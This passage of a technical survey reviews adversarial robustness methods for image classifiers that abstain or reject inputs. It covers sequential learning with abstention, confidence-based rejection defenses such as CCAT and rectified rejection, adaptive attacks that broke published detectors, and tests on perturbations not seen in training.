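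### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must predict a label or abstain on each input as it arrives, over T rounds. Each input is either normal or injected by an attacker, who may inject any number of inputs of any kind. The learner sees the correct label after every round but never learns which inputs the attacker injected. Wrong predictions always count as errors, while abstentions count only on normal inputs.

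Suppose the true rule is a threshold between 0 and 1. Each label narrows the range in which the threshold may lie. An attacker who always injects a point inside this range can force a learner that must answer to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rounds, T. A learner that abstains inside the range and answers outside it makes no mistakes. It also seldom abstains on normal inputs. The nth normal input falls inside the range only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier ones on its side, which happens with probability at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 abstentions.

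Abstaining whenever the label is uncertain doesn't work for intervals, because almost every input may remain uncertain. For general classes, Goel and colleagues propose a learner that sometimes answers despite uncertainty, but only if a mistake would rule out many possibilities. It tracks the probability that k random normal inputs could still have every combination of labels, given the labels seen so far. For each new input, it calculates how much of this probability would remain under each label. If at least 60% would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label under which more would remain.

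Each mistake therefore reduces the probability to less than 60% of its previous value. The learner starts at k = d and moves from k to k − 1 once the probability is low enough. Over T rounds, it makes at most d² log T mistakes on average and abstains on at most 6d normal inputs on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, these limits are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions on normal inputs, however many inputs the attacker injects.

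To calculate these probabilities, the learner must know the distribution of normal inputs. For learners without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues proved bounds only for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. These bounds on both kinds of error are of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected inaccuracies in their proofs. For rectangles in p dimensions, the revised bound is about √p times the original.

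### Unknown distributions and noisy labels

Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the increase from log T to √T is unavoidable, using a class of VC dimension 1. Their attacker divides the stream into about √T blocks of √T rounds. One block, chosen at random, contains the normal inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in all the others. The blocks look alike to the learner, so each abstention has about a 1/√T chance of falling on a normal input, and each answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Over T rounds, these errors add up to about √T whatever the learner does.

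Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove a guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension $d$, even when the learner does not know the distribution of normal inputs. The guarantee assumes that the attacker fixes all injected inputs in advance. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the learner makes about $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes over $T$ inputs and abstains on about $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ normal inputs. For linear classifiers, Yu and Blanchard also prove a comparable guarantee against attackers who adapt to the learner, but it is still unknown whether one exists for every class with finite VC dimension.

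All these results except part of Heinzler's assume correct labels. Heinzler also analyzes thresholds when each label is wrong with a fixed probability below 1/2 and the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs. This analysis assumes that the attacker cannot inject inputs from regions where normal inputs never occur, which excludes the strangest inputs. On average, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the true threshold would. But with 10% of labels wrong, the bound on abstentions over a million rounds is about 28,000, a thousand times the bound without noise.

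*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows the attacker to choose every label arbitrarily. The learner uses pairs of functions, one never above the other. Each pair answers where its functions agree and abstains where they differ. The learner picks a pair at random each round, and pairs that have made mistakes become less likely to be picked. The guarantee limits only the mistakes beyond those of the best single function in the class, so if that function mislabels 30% of the stream, the learner may too.

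The table gives growth rates, omitting constants and factors that depend only on the class. It also omits logarithmic factors where the rate is polynomial. For methods that can trade mistakes against abstentions, it gives the rates when the two grow equally fast.

| Result | Normal distribution | Labels | Functions | Mistakes | Abstentions on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | known | correct | any with finite VC dimension | log T | constant |
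| Goel and colleagues | unknown | correct | VC dimension 1, rectangles | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Heinzler | known | randomly flipped | thresholds | constant (excess) | log² T |
| Edelman and Goel | unknown | correct | linear classifiers in the plane | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | unknown | correct | any with finite VC dimension | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Montasser | unknown | correct | linear classifiers, threshold networks | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
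| Montasser | unknown | arbitrary | linear classifiers, threshold networks | T^(2/3) (excess) | T^(2/3) |

Over a million rounds, T^(1/2) is 1,000 (0.1% of the rounds), T^(2/3) is 10,000 (1%) and T^(3/4) is about 32,000 (3.2%).

### Large movements in a random direction

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider a model closer to neural networks. A small change to an image can greatly change the features from which a network computes its class scores, so their attacker may move the features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace. The true label stays the same.

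They prove that any classifier that must always answer has at least one vulnerable class. For nearly every input of that class, the attacker succeeds in almost half of all directions or more. In a very large ball around the data, at least one class fills half the volume or less, so a random path away from the data often leaves that class, and changing the boundary to protect it makes another class vulnerable.

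Their alternative finds the nearest training point in feature space and returns its label if it lies within a distance τ. Otherwise it abstains. The attacker must now get within τ of a training point from another class. If there is one such point, at a distance of 10τ, a random line passes close enough with a probability of 6.4% in two dimensions and 0.5% in three. With m training points, D feature dimensions and an attack subspace of dimension k, the robust error for an input is at most

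$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-k/D}}\right)^{D-k}$$

where r is the distance to the nearest training point of another class and c is a constant. The bound requires τ to be much smaller than $r\sqrt{1-k/D}$. The classifier rarely abstains on clean inputs if each class forms dense clusters that the training points cover well.

On CIFAR-10, with 512 features and attacks along one random line, a linear classifier had a robust error of 100%. Thresholded nearest neighbors reduced this to 4.8% while abstaining on 3.3% of clean images. This required training the features with labels and removing training points close to another class. Without removing those points, robust error was 33.4%. With the same settings but features learned without labels, the method abstained on half of the clean images.

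These figures do not measure robustness to attacks on pixels. An attacker who can follow the network's gradients chooses a perturbation for its effect on the features, so the features do not move in a random direction. Balcan and colleagues also allow some directions to be more likely than others, but their bound grows in proportion to how concentrated the directions are.

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, use a similar rule to decide which of two known distributions produced a set of samples. Their test chooses a distribution only if the observed frequencies are close to it, and otherwise abstains. They prove that if an attacker can replace a random subset of the samples, this test gives the best possible trade-off between the rates at which the different errors shrink.

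### Why the reduction still holds

Tramèr's reduction assumes that the detector is fixed before the attack, that the attacker can move an input only a limited distance under some metric, and that a perturbed input keeps its original label. Rejectron decides what to reject after seeing the attacked inputs, and its guarantee covers mistakes only on those inputs. The classifier in Tramèr's reduction would have to search nearby for another accepted input, which the guarantee may not cover, so that input's label might be wrong.

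Goldwasser et al. and Goel et al. also judge every input by its own correct label. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the right answer, though it would count as an error under a perturbation threat model with a budget large enough to allow the change. The sequential learner has a further advantage because it sees the correct label after each round and may make some mistakes while it learns.

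In the model of Balcan and colleagues, the attacker knows the random direction, but the classifier is not given it. If it were, it could search the line through its input in that direction for a point that the nearest-neighbor rule accepts. The original features lie on that line, so the search would return the right label whenever the rule accepts those features with the correct label and the attack on the rule fails. Abstaining would then only save time, as with adversarial frames.

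### What deep networks lack

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, and even the small network used for CCAT has 4.3 million weights. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an equal number of test images and δ = 1%, the Rejectron bound is below 10% only if the VC dimension is about 15 or less. If the VC dimension is above about 1,500, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Networks often generalize much better than such bounds suggest, so the method might still work, but the theorem would not explain why.

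Some methods also need a batch of test inputs before they can respond to any of them. This works for a service that screens uploaded images overnight, but not for a car that must respond to each road sign as it appears. The sequential methods respond immediately, but they need correct labels afterward, at least for the inputs they answer.

These methods may also take too much computation. Rejectron needs a learner that finds the function with the fewest errors, which gradient training of a deep network does not guarantee. For the sequential learner that knows the distribution, Edelman and Goel note that the number of samples needed to estimate the necessary probabilities directly grows as T to a power proportional to d. Goel and colleagues leave open whether any polynomial-time method exists, even for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. Montasser's method maintains a weight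 for every pair of functions. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the bound on the number of pairs grows roughly as (dT)^d, ignoring constants in the exponent, which is 10^70 for ten dimensions and a million rounds.

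## Do these defenses survive attacks that seek high confidence?

No theorem guarantees that a deep network that rejects inputs by confidence is robust, so the evidence for its robustness is mostly failed attacks. An attack may fail only because the attacker pursued the wrong goal or stopped too early. Standard attacks try to change the label, but an attack on a model that can reject inputs must also make the model confident enough to accept the input with the wrong label.

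A high score against AutoAttack is weak evidence that a model with rejection is robust, because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label and is not designed to make a wrong label confident once it has succeeded. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained with rectified rejection labeled 48.62% of the images correctly without rejection. At 95% TPR, its accuracy on the images it accepted was 84.32%, which implies that it rejected more than four in five of the images it mislabeled. Under 100 steps of PGD at the same budget, the accuracy of rectified rejection on accepted images was only 58.21%.

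### Three goals for an attack

Researchers have used three objectives to attack confidence-based rejection. Here $f_k$ is the probability of class k, y is the true class and δ is the perturbation.

| Goal | What the attack maximizes | Weakness against a model that rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the true class | $-\log f_y(x+\delta)$ | may spread the probability over several wrong classes |
| Raise the best wrong class | $\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta)$ | may settle on a class that never reaches the threshold |
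| Raise each wrong class in turn | $\log f_j(x+\delta)$, separately for every $j\neq y$ | needs a separate search for each wrong class |

Standard PGD uses the first objective, and CCAT's own attack uses the second. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* uses the third and keeps the image with the highest wrong-class probability.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.03 for "dog" and 0.01 for "frog". An attack that targets the most likely wrong class raises the probability of "dog". If that probability levels off at 0.35, the network rejects the image and the attack fails. An attack that tries every class might raise "frog" to 0.6, which is above the threshold.

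The logarithm also changes the gradient's length. For a single class, the gradient of $\log f_j$ points in the same direction as the gradient of $f_j$ but is $1/f_j$ times as long, which is a thousand times at a probability of 0.001. The length doesn't affect a single step that uses only the gradient's sign. But many attacks use momentum, which adds up gradients from successive steps, and without the logarithm the early steps may contribute almost nothing to the sum.

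An attacker who knows the threshold can also use computation more efficiently. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes software for combining attacks, recommends concentrating on images for which confidence in a wrong label has not yet reached the threshold. If an image has two adversarial versions, the attacker should keep the one with higher confidence.

### Detectors that later attacks broke

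Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Their attack chooses a target class t and looks for a small perturbation that also makes the following loss small, where the z are the class scores before softmax:

$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The loss falls as the target class's score rises above the next-highest score, until the gap reaches κ. With κ = 0, the target class only just scores highest, but with κ = 5 it is at least $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as any other class, so with ten classes its confidence is at least 0.94. An attacker can therefore choose κ to aim for whatever confidence the threshold requires.

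Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods. They first attacked only the classifier, as someone unaware of the detector would, and six methods performed much worse than researchers had believed. They then designed an attack loss for each detector. Against these attacks, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most obvious choice of loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

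One of the ten was Grosse and colleagues' defense, which adds an "outlier" class to the network. After training on this kind of attack, the network detected 98.5% of the adversarial digits made for an undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the network detected only 70% of the attacks that ignored the defense, while rejecting 40% of clean images.

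Another method used a separate network as its detector. Carlini and Wagner merged this detector with the classifier by adding an "adversarial" class, whose score was the highest ordinary score multiplied by 1 + d, where d is the detector's output and is positive for inputs it flags. The new class gets the highest score when the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack on the merged network therefore had to fool both the classifier and the detector, and it also succeeded every time.

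Some detectors fail just because attacks vary in confidence. *ML-LOO* (2019) notes this problem for local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a detector that estimates the dimension of the data around an input from its nearest neighbors. *ML-LOO* therefore tests detectors against attacks with the confidence margin κ set to 0, 50, or a random odd number from 1 to 29. Stutz and colleagues measured a robust error of 99.0% for LID on CIFAR-10, using attacks that targeted the classifier's predictions and ignored LID's score.

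Researchers came to expect an adaptive attack in every paper that proposed a defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing the attack after the defense is final and redesigning it if the defense changes. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defenses whose papers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

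### When the attacker has two goals

An attacker facing a separate detector must fool both the classifier and the detector, and these goals can conflict. The usual approach is to minimize a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, with a weight λ on the score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) argues that this often wastes the perturbation budget. For example, the attack may lower the detector's score far more than necessary while the classifier still labels the image correctly. A value of λ that works early in the search may also be wrong by the end.

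Their first remedy is to pursue one goal at a time. Each step attacks the classifier if it does not yet return the target label, and the detector otherwise. This removes λ, but when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the one before.

The second remedy removes the conflicting part of each step. Let u be the direction that best fools the classifier and v the direction that best fools the detector. When working on the classifier, the attack moves along

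$$u_\perp = u-\frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

In a two-pixel image with u = (3, 1) and v = (−1, 1), a step along u would make the detector more likely to flag the image, because u · v = −2. The corrected direction, (2, 2), is perpendicular to v, so a small step along it barely changes the detector's score but still moves the image toward misclassification.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the orthogonal attack on four published detectors. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0% each time, while the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of these, the Honeypot defense, plants patterns in the network that are easy for an attacker to find, then flags inputs that produce similar internal activity. A simple one-step attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector recognized the attacked images almost perfectly. The original Honeypot paper had reported that 2% of attacks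 succeeded at a budget of 0.01. With a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images, the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image, and with one that rejects half of them, it succeeded on 93%. A version that worked on one goal at a time, without the correction, succeeded on 99.8% and 50.5% at the same thresholds.

The conflict largely disappears when the rejection score is confidence itself. If an image gets a probability of 0.7 for a wrong class, the model returns the wrong label and accepts it at any threshold up to 0.7. The attacker still needs a search that can find such an image, but the search doesn't need λ or orthogonal steps.

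*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which adaptive attacks kept breaking new defenses. It lists adversarial training among the few defenses that have held up.

### Two readings of CCAT's own tests

Stutz and colleagues designed their tests of CCAT with this history in mind. Their main attack was the one used in CCAT's training, PGD with backtracking (which keeps only the steps that help), but with 1,000 steps instead of 40. They ran it on each image ten times from random starting points and once from the unmodified image. They also ran standard PGD with 50 restarts and five attacks that need only the network's outputs. They counted an image as an error if any run found a version that the network misclassified but did not reject.

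The table gives the robust error on SVHN at 99% TPR, in percent.

| Training | Best single run | Second-best run | All runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, half clean | 52.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| CCAT | 23.6 | 13.7 | 39.1 |

Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. Against adversarial training, one run found 93% of the mistakes that all the runs combined found, but against CCAT the best run found only 60%. Attacks on CCAT also needed up to 1,000 steps, compared with 200 for adversarial training. An attacker with little computing power would therefore have more trouble with CCAT.

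But robust error counts every image for which an adversarial perturbation exists, however hard it is to find. Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs all ended at similar losses, but the runs against CCAT varied so much that more runs might well have found more mistakes. The 39.1% is therefore a lower bound, and CCAT's true robust error may be much higher.

CCAT's training may itself make the search difficult, which would be a form of gradient masking. The target distribution is practically uniform for perturbations of at least half the budget, so an attack that starts from a random perturbation that large may find almost no gradient to follow. This would explain why the most successful run started from the unmodified image, where confidence changes steeply.

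### Retests of CCAT

Two later papers attacked CCAT again. On CIFAR-10, both used a budget of 8/255 (0.031) instead of 0.03, which slightly favors the attacker. They also used a higher threshold, set at 95% TPR instead of 99%, which favors the defense.

Pang and colleagues used a multi-target attack, which pushes the image toward each of the nine wrong classes in turn. It runs 20 restarts of 100 steps for each class, or 18,000 steps per image. The table shows the percentage accuracy on accepted images under this attack and under PGD (100 steps and 10 restarts).

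| Training | Rejection score | PGD | Multi-target | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | rectified confidence | 58.21 | 56.18 | 2.0 |
| TRADES | confidence | 57.62 | 53.69 | 3.9 |
| CARL | margin | 51.67 | 46.17 | 5.5 |
| ATRO | margin | 36.04 | 32.53 | 3.5 |
| CCAT | confidence | 51.68 | 34.21 | 17.5 |
| CCAT | rectified confidence | 53.89 | 36.48 | 17.4 |

Neither attack takes the rejection rule into account, but pushing toward each class separately still lowers CCAT's accuracy by 17 points, at least three times the drop for any other training method. CCAT's accuracy also differed widely between two versions of another attack, GAMA, at 49.78% and 38.01%, compared with 57.57% and 54.08% for adversarial training with rectified confidence. CCAT's score thus depends unusually heavily on the choice of attack.

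*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* compares two confidence-seeking attacks on the same CCAT networks, trained with the original settings. One is PGD with backtracking, with 1,000 steps and 10 random restarts. The other raises the log-probability of each wrong class in turn. The table gives robust error with detection, in percent, with the threshold set at 99% TPR for MNIST and 95% for the other two datasets.

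| Dataset | PGD with backtracking | Each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.5 | 16.8 |
| SVHN | 35.9 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.3 | 72.3 |

The second attack breaks many images that the first one misses, so the first had not converged. The second attack's objective may not be the only reason, because it also uses more steps. Each run takes only 200 steps, but the attack is run for every combination of nine classes, three step sizes and at least five starting points. The total is at least 27,000 steps per image, compared with roughly 10,000 for the first attack.

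PGD with backtracking was also only one of the seven attacks in the original evaluation, so the table may exaggerate what Stutz and colleagues missed. The retest also counts rejected clean images as errors, which the original formula does not. On SVHN, CCAT rejects 7.7% of clean images, so at least 47% of the images in the retest must have an accepted version with a wrong label. The original tests found 39.1%, even though their lower threshold should have made attacks easier. The retest used a new network and a slightly larger budget, but the seven original attacks probably still missed many adversarial examples on SVHN.

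The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 63% to 72%. Stutz and colleagues measured 66.0% at the same TPR, so the seven attacks together may have come close to the true figure on CIFAR-10.

### Plain thresholds and rectified rejection

The same paper also attacked other rejection methods. For models that reject by confidence, the attack raises confidence in each wrong class in turn. For rectified rejection, it maximizes the logarithm of the wrong class's probability multiplied by the output of the extra head, so it targets both the label and the rejection score. Each evaluation also includes AutoAttack. The table gives the percentage robust error with detection on 1,000 images per dataset. For models without rejection, this is the ordinary robust error.

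| Training | Rejection | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 15.3 | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial | confidence threshold | 8.4 | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial | rectified confidence | 8.8 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| TRADES | none | 10.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| TRADES | confidence threshold | 6.0 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial | extra "abstain" class | 13.5 | 66.2 | 53.3 |
| CCAT | confidence threshold | 16.8 | 54.7 | 72.3 |

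Under the stronger attack, CCAT loses its advantage on SVHN, where its error is about the same as that of adversarial training with a plain threshold and almost 8 points higher than that of TRADES. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error is 22 points higher than that of either method. Adding AutoAttack, a label-changing attack, to the confidence-seeking attack did not raise CCAT's error on any of the three datasets.

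Rectified rejection survives the attack far better than CCAT but does no better than a plain threshold. Its error is 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the threshold's on the three datasets. With 1,000 images, each SVHN and CIFAR-10 figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, rectified rejection did better than the threshold, but by a similarly small margin. Neither paper gives strong evidence that training a head to recognize mistakes helps once an attacker targets it.

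The plain threshold also adds little except on MNIST, where it removes nearly half of the robust error. It removes only about one point on SVHN and one to two and a half on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network avoids collapse under high-confidence attacks because it already resists them without rejection. The paper's best results, such as 42.9% on CIFAR-10, come from its own method, which rejects an input when a small further change would alter the label.

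### Recent detectors

Newer work often applies adversarial training to the detector itself. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce it. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) similarly trains a second network to check an ordinary classifier's labels.

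*Learning to Verify* also shows that a plain confidence threshold offers almost no protection to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, 99.4% of the adversarial images that fooled the classifier also passed a threshold set to reject about 5% of clean images. On SVHN, 97.2% passed, as did 99.9% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Three detectors based on class scores or internal features let through 98% to 100% of such adversarial images on CIFAR-10. In each case, the attack targeted the detector's own score.

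The verifier faced three kinds of L-infinity attack at 8/255, each designed to fool both networks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, used in training | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, which adjusts its own step size | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack followed by PGD on both networks | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |

The figures are the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier. Their close agreement is more reassuring than the scattered results for CCAT, but the attacks are similar. Each uses 80 steps of optimization against both networks and tries only one target class per image. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes would succeed at least as often, and CCAT's accuracy fell sharply when Pang and colleagues tried all nine. The true share on CIFAR-10 is therefore probably higher than 57%.

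In one CIFAR-10 comparison, removing adversarial training from the verifier increased the share of attacks that got past it from 53.8% to 99.8%. The method's other new component uses patterns of internal activity, called signatures, to generate harder training examples. Removing this component reduced the share from 57.2% to 51.1%, so the signatures made detection worse, although they improved accuracy on clean images.

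## Does low confidence carry over to perturbations not seen in training?

Most of the attacks described so far stayed within the threat model used to train the defense. A real attacker may make larger changes to an image, or change a few pixels completely instead of all of them slightly. Researchers call these unseen attacks. Stutz and colleagues present robustness to them as CCAT's main advantage, although CCAT trains only on L-infinity perturbations within a fixed budget.

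### Why low confidence might extend beyond the budget

CCAT trains only on perturbations within the budget. Its targets are nearly uniform at the edge of the budget, and the low confidence learned there is meant to extend to larger perturbations. The loss doesn't penalize high confidence on those larger perturbations, and rewards it only near clean images of another class, so only tests can show whether the low confidence extends that far.

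To reject perturbations bounded in other norms, the network must do more than keep its confidence low as perturbations grow. On CIFAR-10, perturbations within the training limit of 0.03 per value have an L2 size of at most 1.66, so one of size 2 must exceed that limit in at least one value, though perhaps only slightly. An attacker who can repaint the border of an image can exceed it by much more, for example by turning a black pixel white. To reject both kinds of perturbation, the network has to be confident only near natural images, not just unconfident on the perturbations it trained on.

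### CCAT's own tests

Stutz and colleagues tested attacks under four norms and three other kinds of input. Adversarial frames let the attacker set the pixels along the image's border to any value. The frame is two pixels wide on MNIST and three on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it covers about a third of a CIFAR-10 image. Distal inputs start as random noise, which PGD then changes slightly to raise the model's confidence. No label is correct for them, so the model should reject them all. Corruptions such as blur, noise and compression involve no attacker.

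The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on half clean and half adversarial images, at 99% TPR. The first five rows give robust error, the distal row gives the share of inputs accepted, and the last row gives the error on accepted images. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. Where a row lists two budgets, the first is for MNIST.

| Unseen input | MNIST, adversarial | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, adversarial | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
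|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.4 or 0.06 | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2, 3 or 2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1, 18 or 24 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0, 15 or 10 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Frames | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Distal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Corruptions | 12.6 | 5.7 | – | – | 16.2 | 8.5 |

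CCAT has the lower error in every comparison, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 it also beats a model trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, with L2 budgets of up to 0.5 and L1 budgets of up to 12. That model's robust error was 88.5% at the larger L2 budget and 68.6% at the larger L1 budget.

Doubling the L-infinity budget used in training raises CCAT's robust error from 7.4% to 11.9% on MNIST, from 39.1% to 53.1% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct test of the mechanism, because the network only has to keep its predictions flat in the same kind of direction. How well it does so seems to depend on how well it learned flat predictions during training. CCAT does worst on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training without clean images has a slightly lower robust error at the larger budget (90.3%) and TRADES, with its larger network, reaches 81.0%.

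The perfect distal results are limited evidence of robustness, because optimized noise is evidently much easier to recognize than a slightly altered photograph. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of each class, also rejected every distal input on SVHN and accepted only 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Yet its robust error against ordinary L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 was 94.1%.

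CCAT also did better on corrupted images in a second test. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted images at 95% TPR for ten kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10. CCAT did better than adversarial training with rectified rejection on all ten, averaging 84.2% against 76.0%. But CCAT is already 5.5 points ahead on clean images, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference. Both papers also exclude rejected images from these figures, so a model can lower its error on corrupted images by rejecting more of them.

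### Larger budgets and stronger attacks

Pang and colleagues also tested CCAT at twice the usual L-infinity budget and under a small L2 budget, using PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts. The table gives percent accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images at 95% TPR when confidence decides which images are rejected.

| Training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 57.30 | 34.77 | 69.10 |
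| TRADES | 57.62 | 37.55 | 67.88 |
| CCAT | 51.68 | 45.12 | 67.07 |

When the L-infinity budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, CCAT loses less than 7 points of accuracy and the other two lose 20 or more, as would be expected from how CCAT works. But this attack is not designed to produce high confidence. At 8/255, the multi-target attack lowered CCAT's accuracy by another 17 points, and a similar drop at 16/255 would eliminate CCAT's lead of about 10 points over adversarial training.

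Under L2, CCAT has no advantage even against this weak attack. The L2 budget is about 0.5, a quarter of the one Stutz and colleagues used. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each input value by only 0.009. This is well within the L-infinity training budget, so ordinary adversarial training still helps.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* repeated the test at larger L-infinity budgets, this time with attacks designed to produce high confidence. The table gives robust error with detection, in percent. The threshold was set at 99% TPR for MNIST and 95% for the other datasets.

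| Training | Rejection | MNIST, 0.4 | SVHN, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 100.0 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Adversarial | confidence threshold | 100.0 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| TRADES | confidence threshold | 100.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 |
| Adversarial | rectified confidence | 100.0 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| CCAT | confidence threshold | 24.5 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Adversarial | label-stability check | 9.6 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
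| TRADES | label-stability check | 13.3 | 81.3 | 78.1 |

On MNIST, CCAT's low confidence extends to perturbations larger than the training budget. CCAT fails on about a quarter of images at these sizes, while every other method that combines adversarial training with a confidence score fails on all of them.

The retest did not reproduce the original result on SVHN. Stutz and colleagues measured a robust error of 53.1% at 0.06, while the retest measured 94.5% at 16/255 (0.063). Even without counting rejected clean images as errors, roughly 87% of images have a version that the model accepts and mislabels. On CIFAR-10, the retest matched the original finding that CCAT gives almost no protection at twice the budget. CCAT's error there is 1.7 points higher than that of adversarial training with a plain threshold, but this difference is too small to rank the two on 1,000 images.

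The label-stability check does best on all three datasets, and it needs no low-confidence training. It rejects an input if PGD can change the label within a small radius, which was 0.1 on MNIST. If the underlying classifier is right on every image within 0.3 of a clean digit, then any image within 0.4 of that digit has a correctly labeled image within 0.1 of it. When the larger perturbation produces a wrong label, the check can find the disagreement and reject the input. This extends protection from 0.3 to 0.4, which is the test's perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN the radius was only 0.0055, which extends protection from 0.031 to about 0.037, far short of the test budget of 0.063. A larger radius would have rejected too many clean images.

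### Norms that still lack a strong retest

No later paper appears to have tested CCAT against stronger L1, L0, adversarial-frame or distal attacks, or to have repeated the L2 tests at the original budgets. CCAT's largest reported advantages on SVHN and CIFAR-10 therefore rest on the same seven attacks that missed many adversarial examples under L-infinity on SVHN.

The L-infinity retests do set a minimum for CCAT's L2 error, because an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can also use every L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255. That minimum is about 47% on SVHN and 63% on CIFAR-10, well above the reported L2 errors. On CIFAR-10, this removes much of CCAT's lead over TRADES, whose L2 error was 70.9%. CCAT could still have a lead over ordinary adversarial training, whose L2 error was 98.4%.

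Rejectors that learn the correct label instead of low confidence can also fail when the attack uses a new norm. *Learning to Verify* trained its verifier on L-infinity attacks of size 8/255, then tested it on L2 attacks of size 3 that were adapted to fool both the classifier and the verifier. The share of adversarial examples that got past the verifier rose from 57.2% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.9% to 94.5% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the verifier rejected only 4.4% of the L2 adversarial examples, while it mistakenly rejected 5.5% of clean images.

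On STL-10, however, the share fell from 51.3% to 37.6%, probably because of image size. STL-10 photographs measure 96 by 96 pixels, so an L2 perturbation of size 3, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.018, well below the training limit of 0.031. On the 32-by-32 images of the other two datasets, the same perturbation changes each value by 0.054. A fixed L2 limit can therefore be a harder test on small images than on large ones.

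### Confidence far from the training data

Even if CCAT's predictions stay flat well beyond the budget, they cannot stay flat forever in a standard network. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, t) for an input t. Most image classifiers, including the ResNets used for CCAT, are of this type. The proof follows an input x as a factor α scales it up:

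1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. As α grows, αx must eventually stay in a single region.
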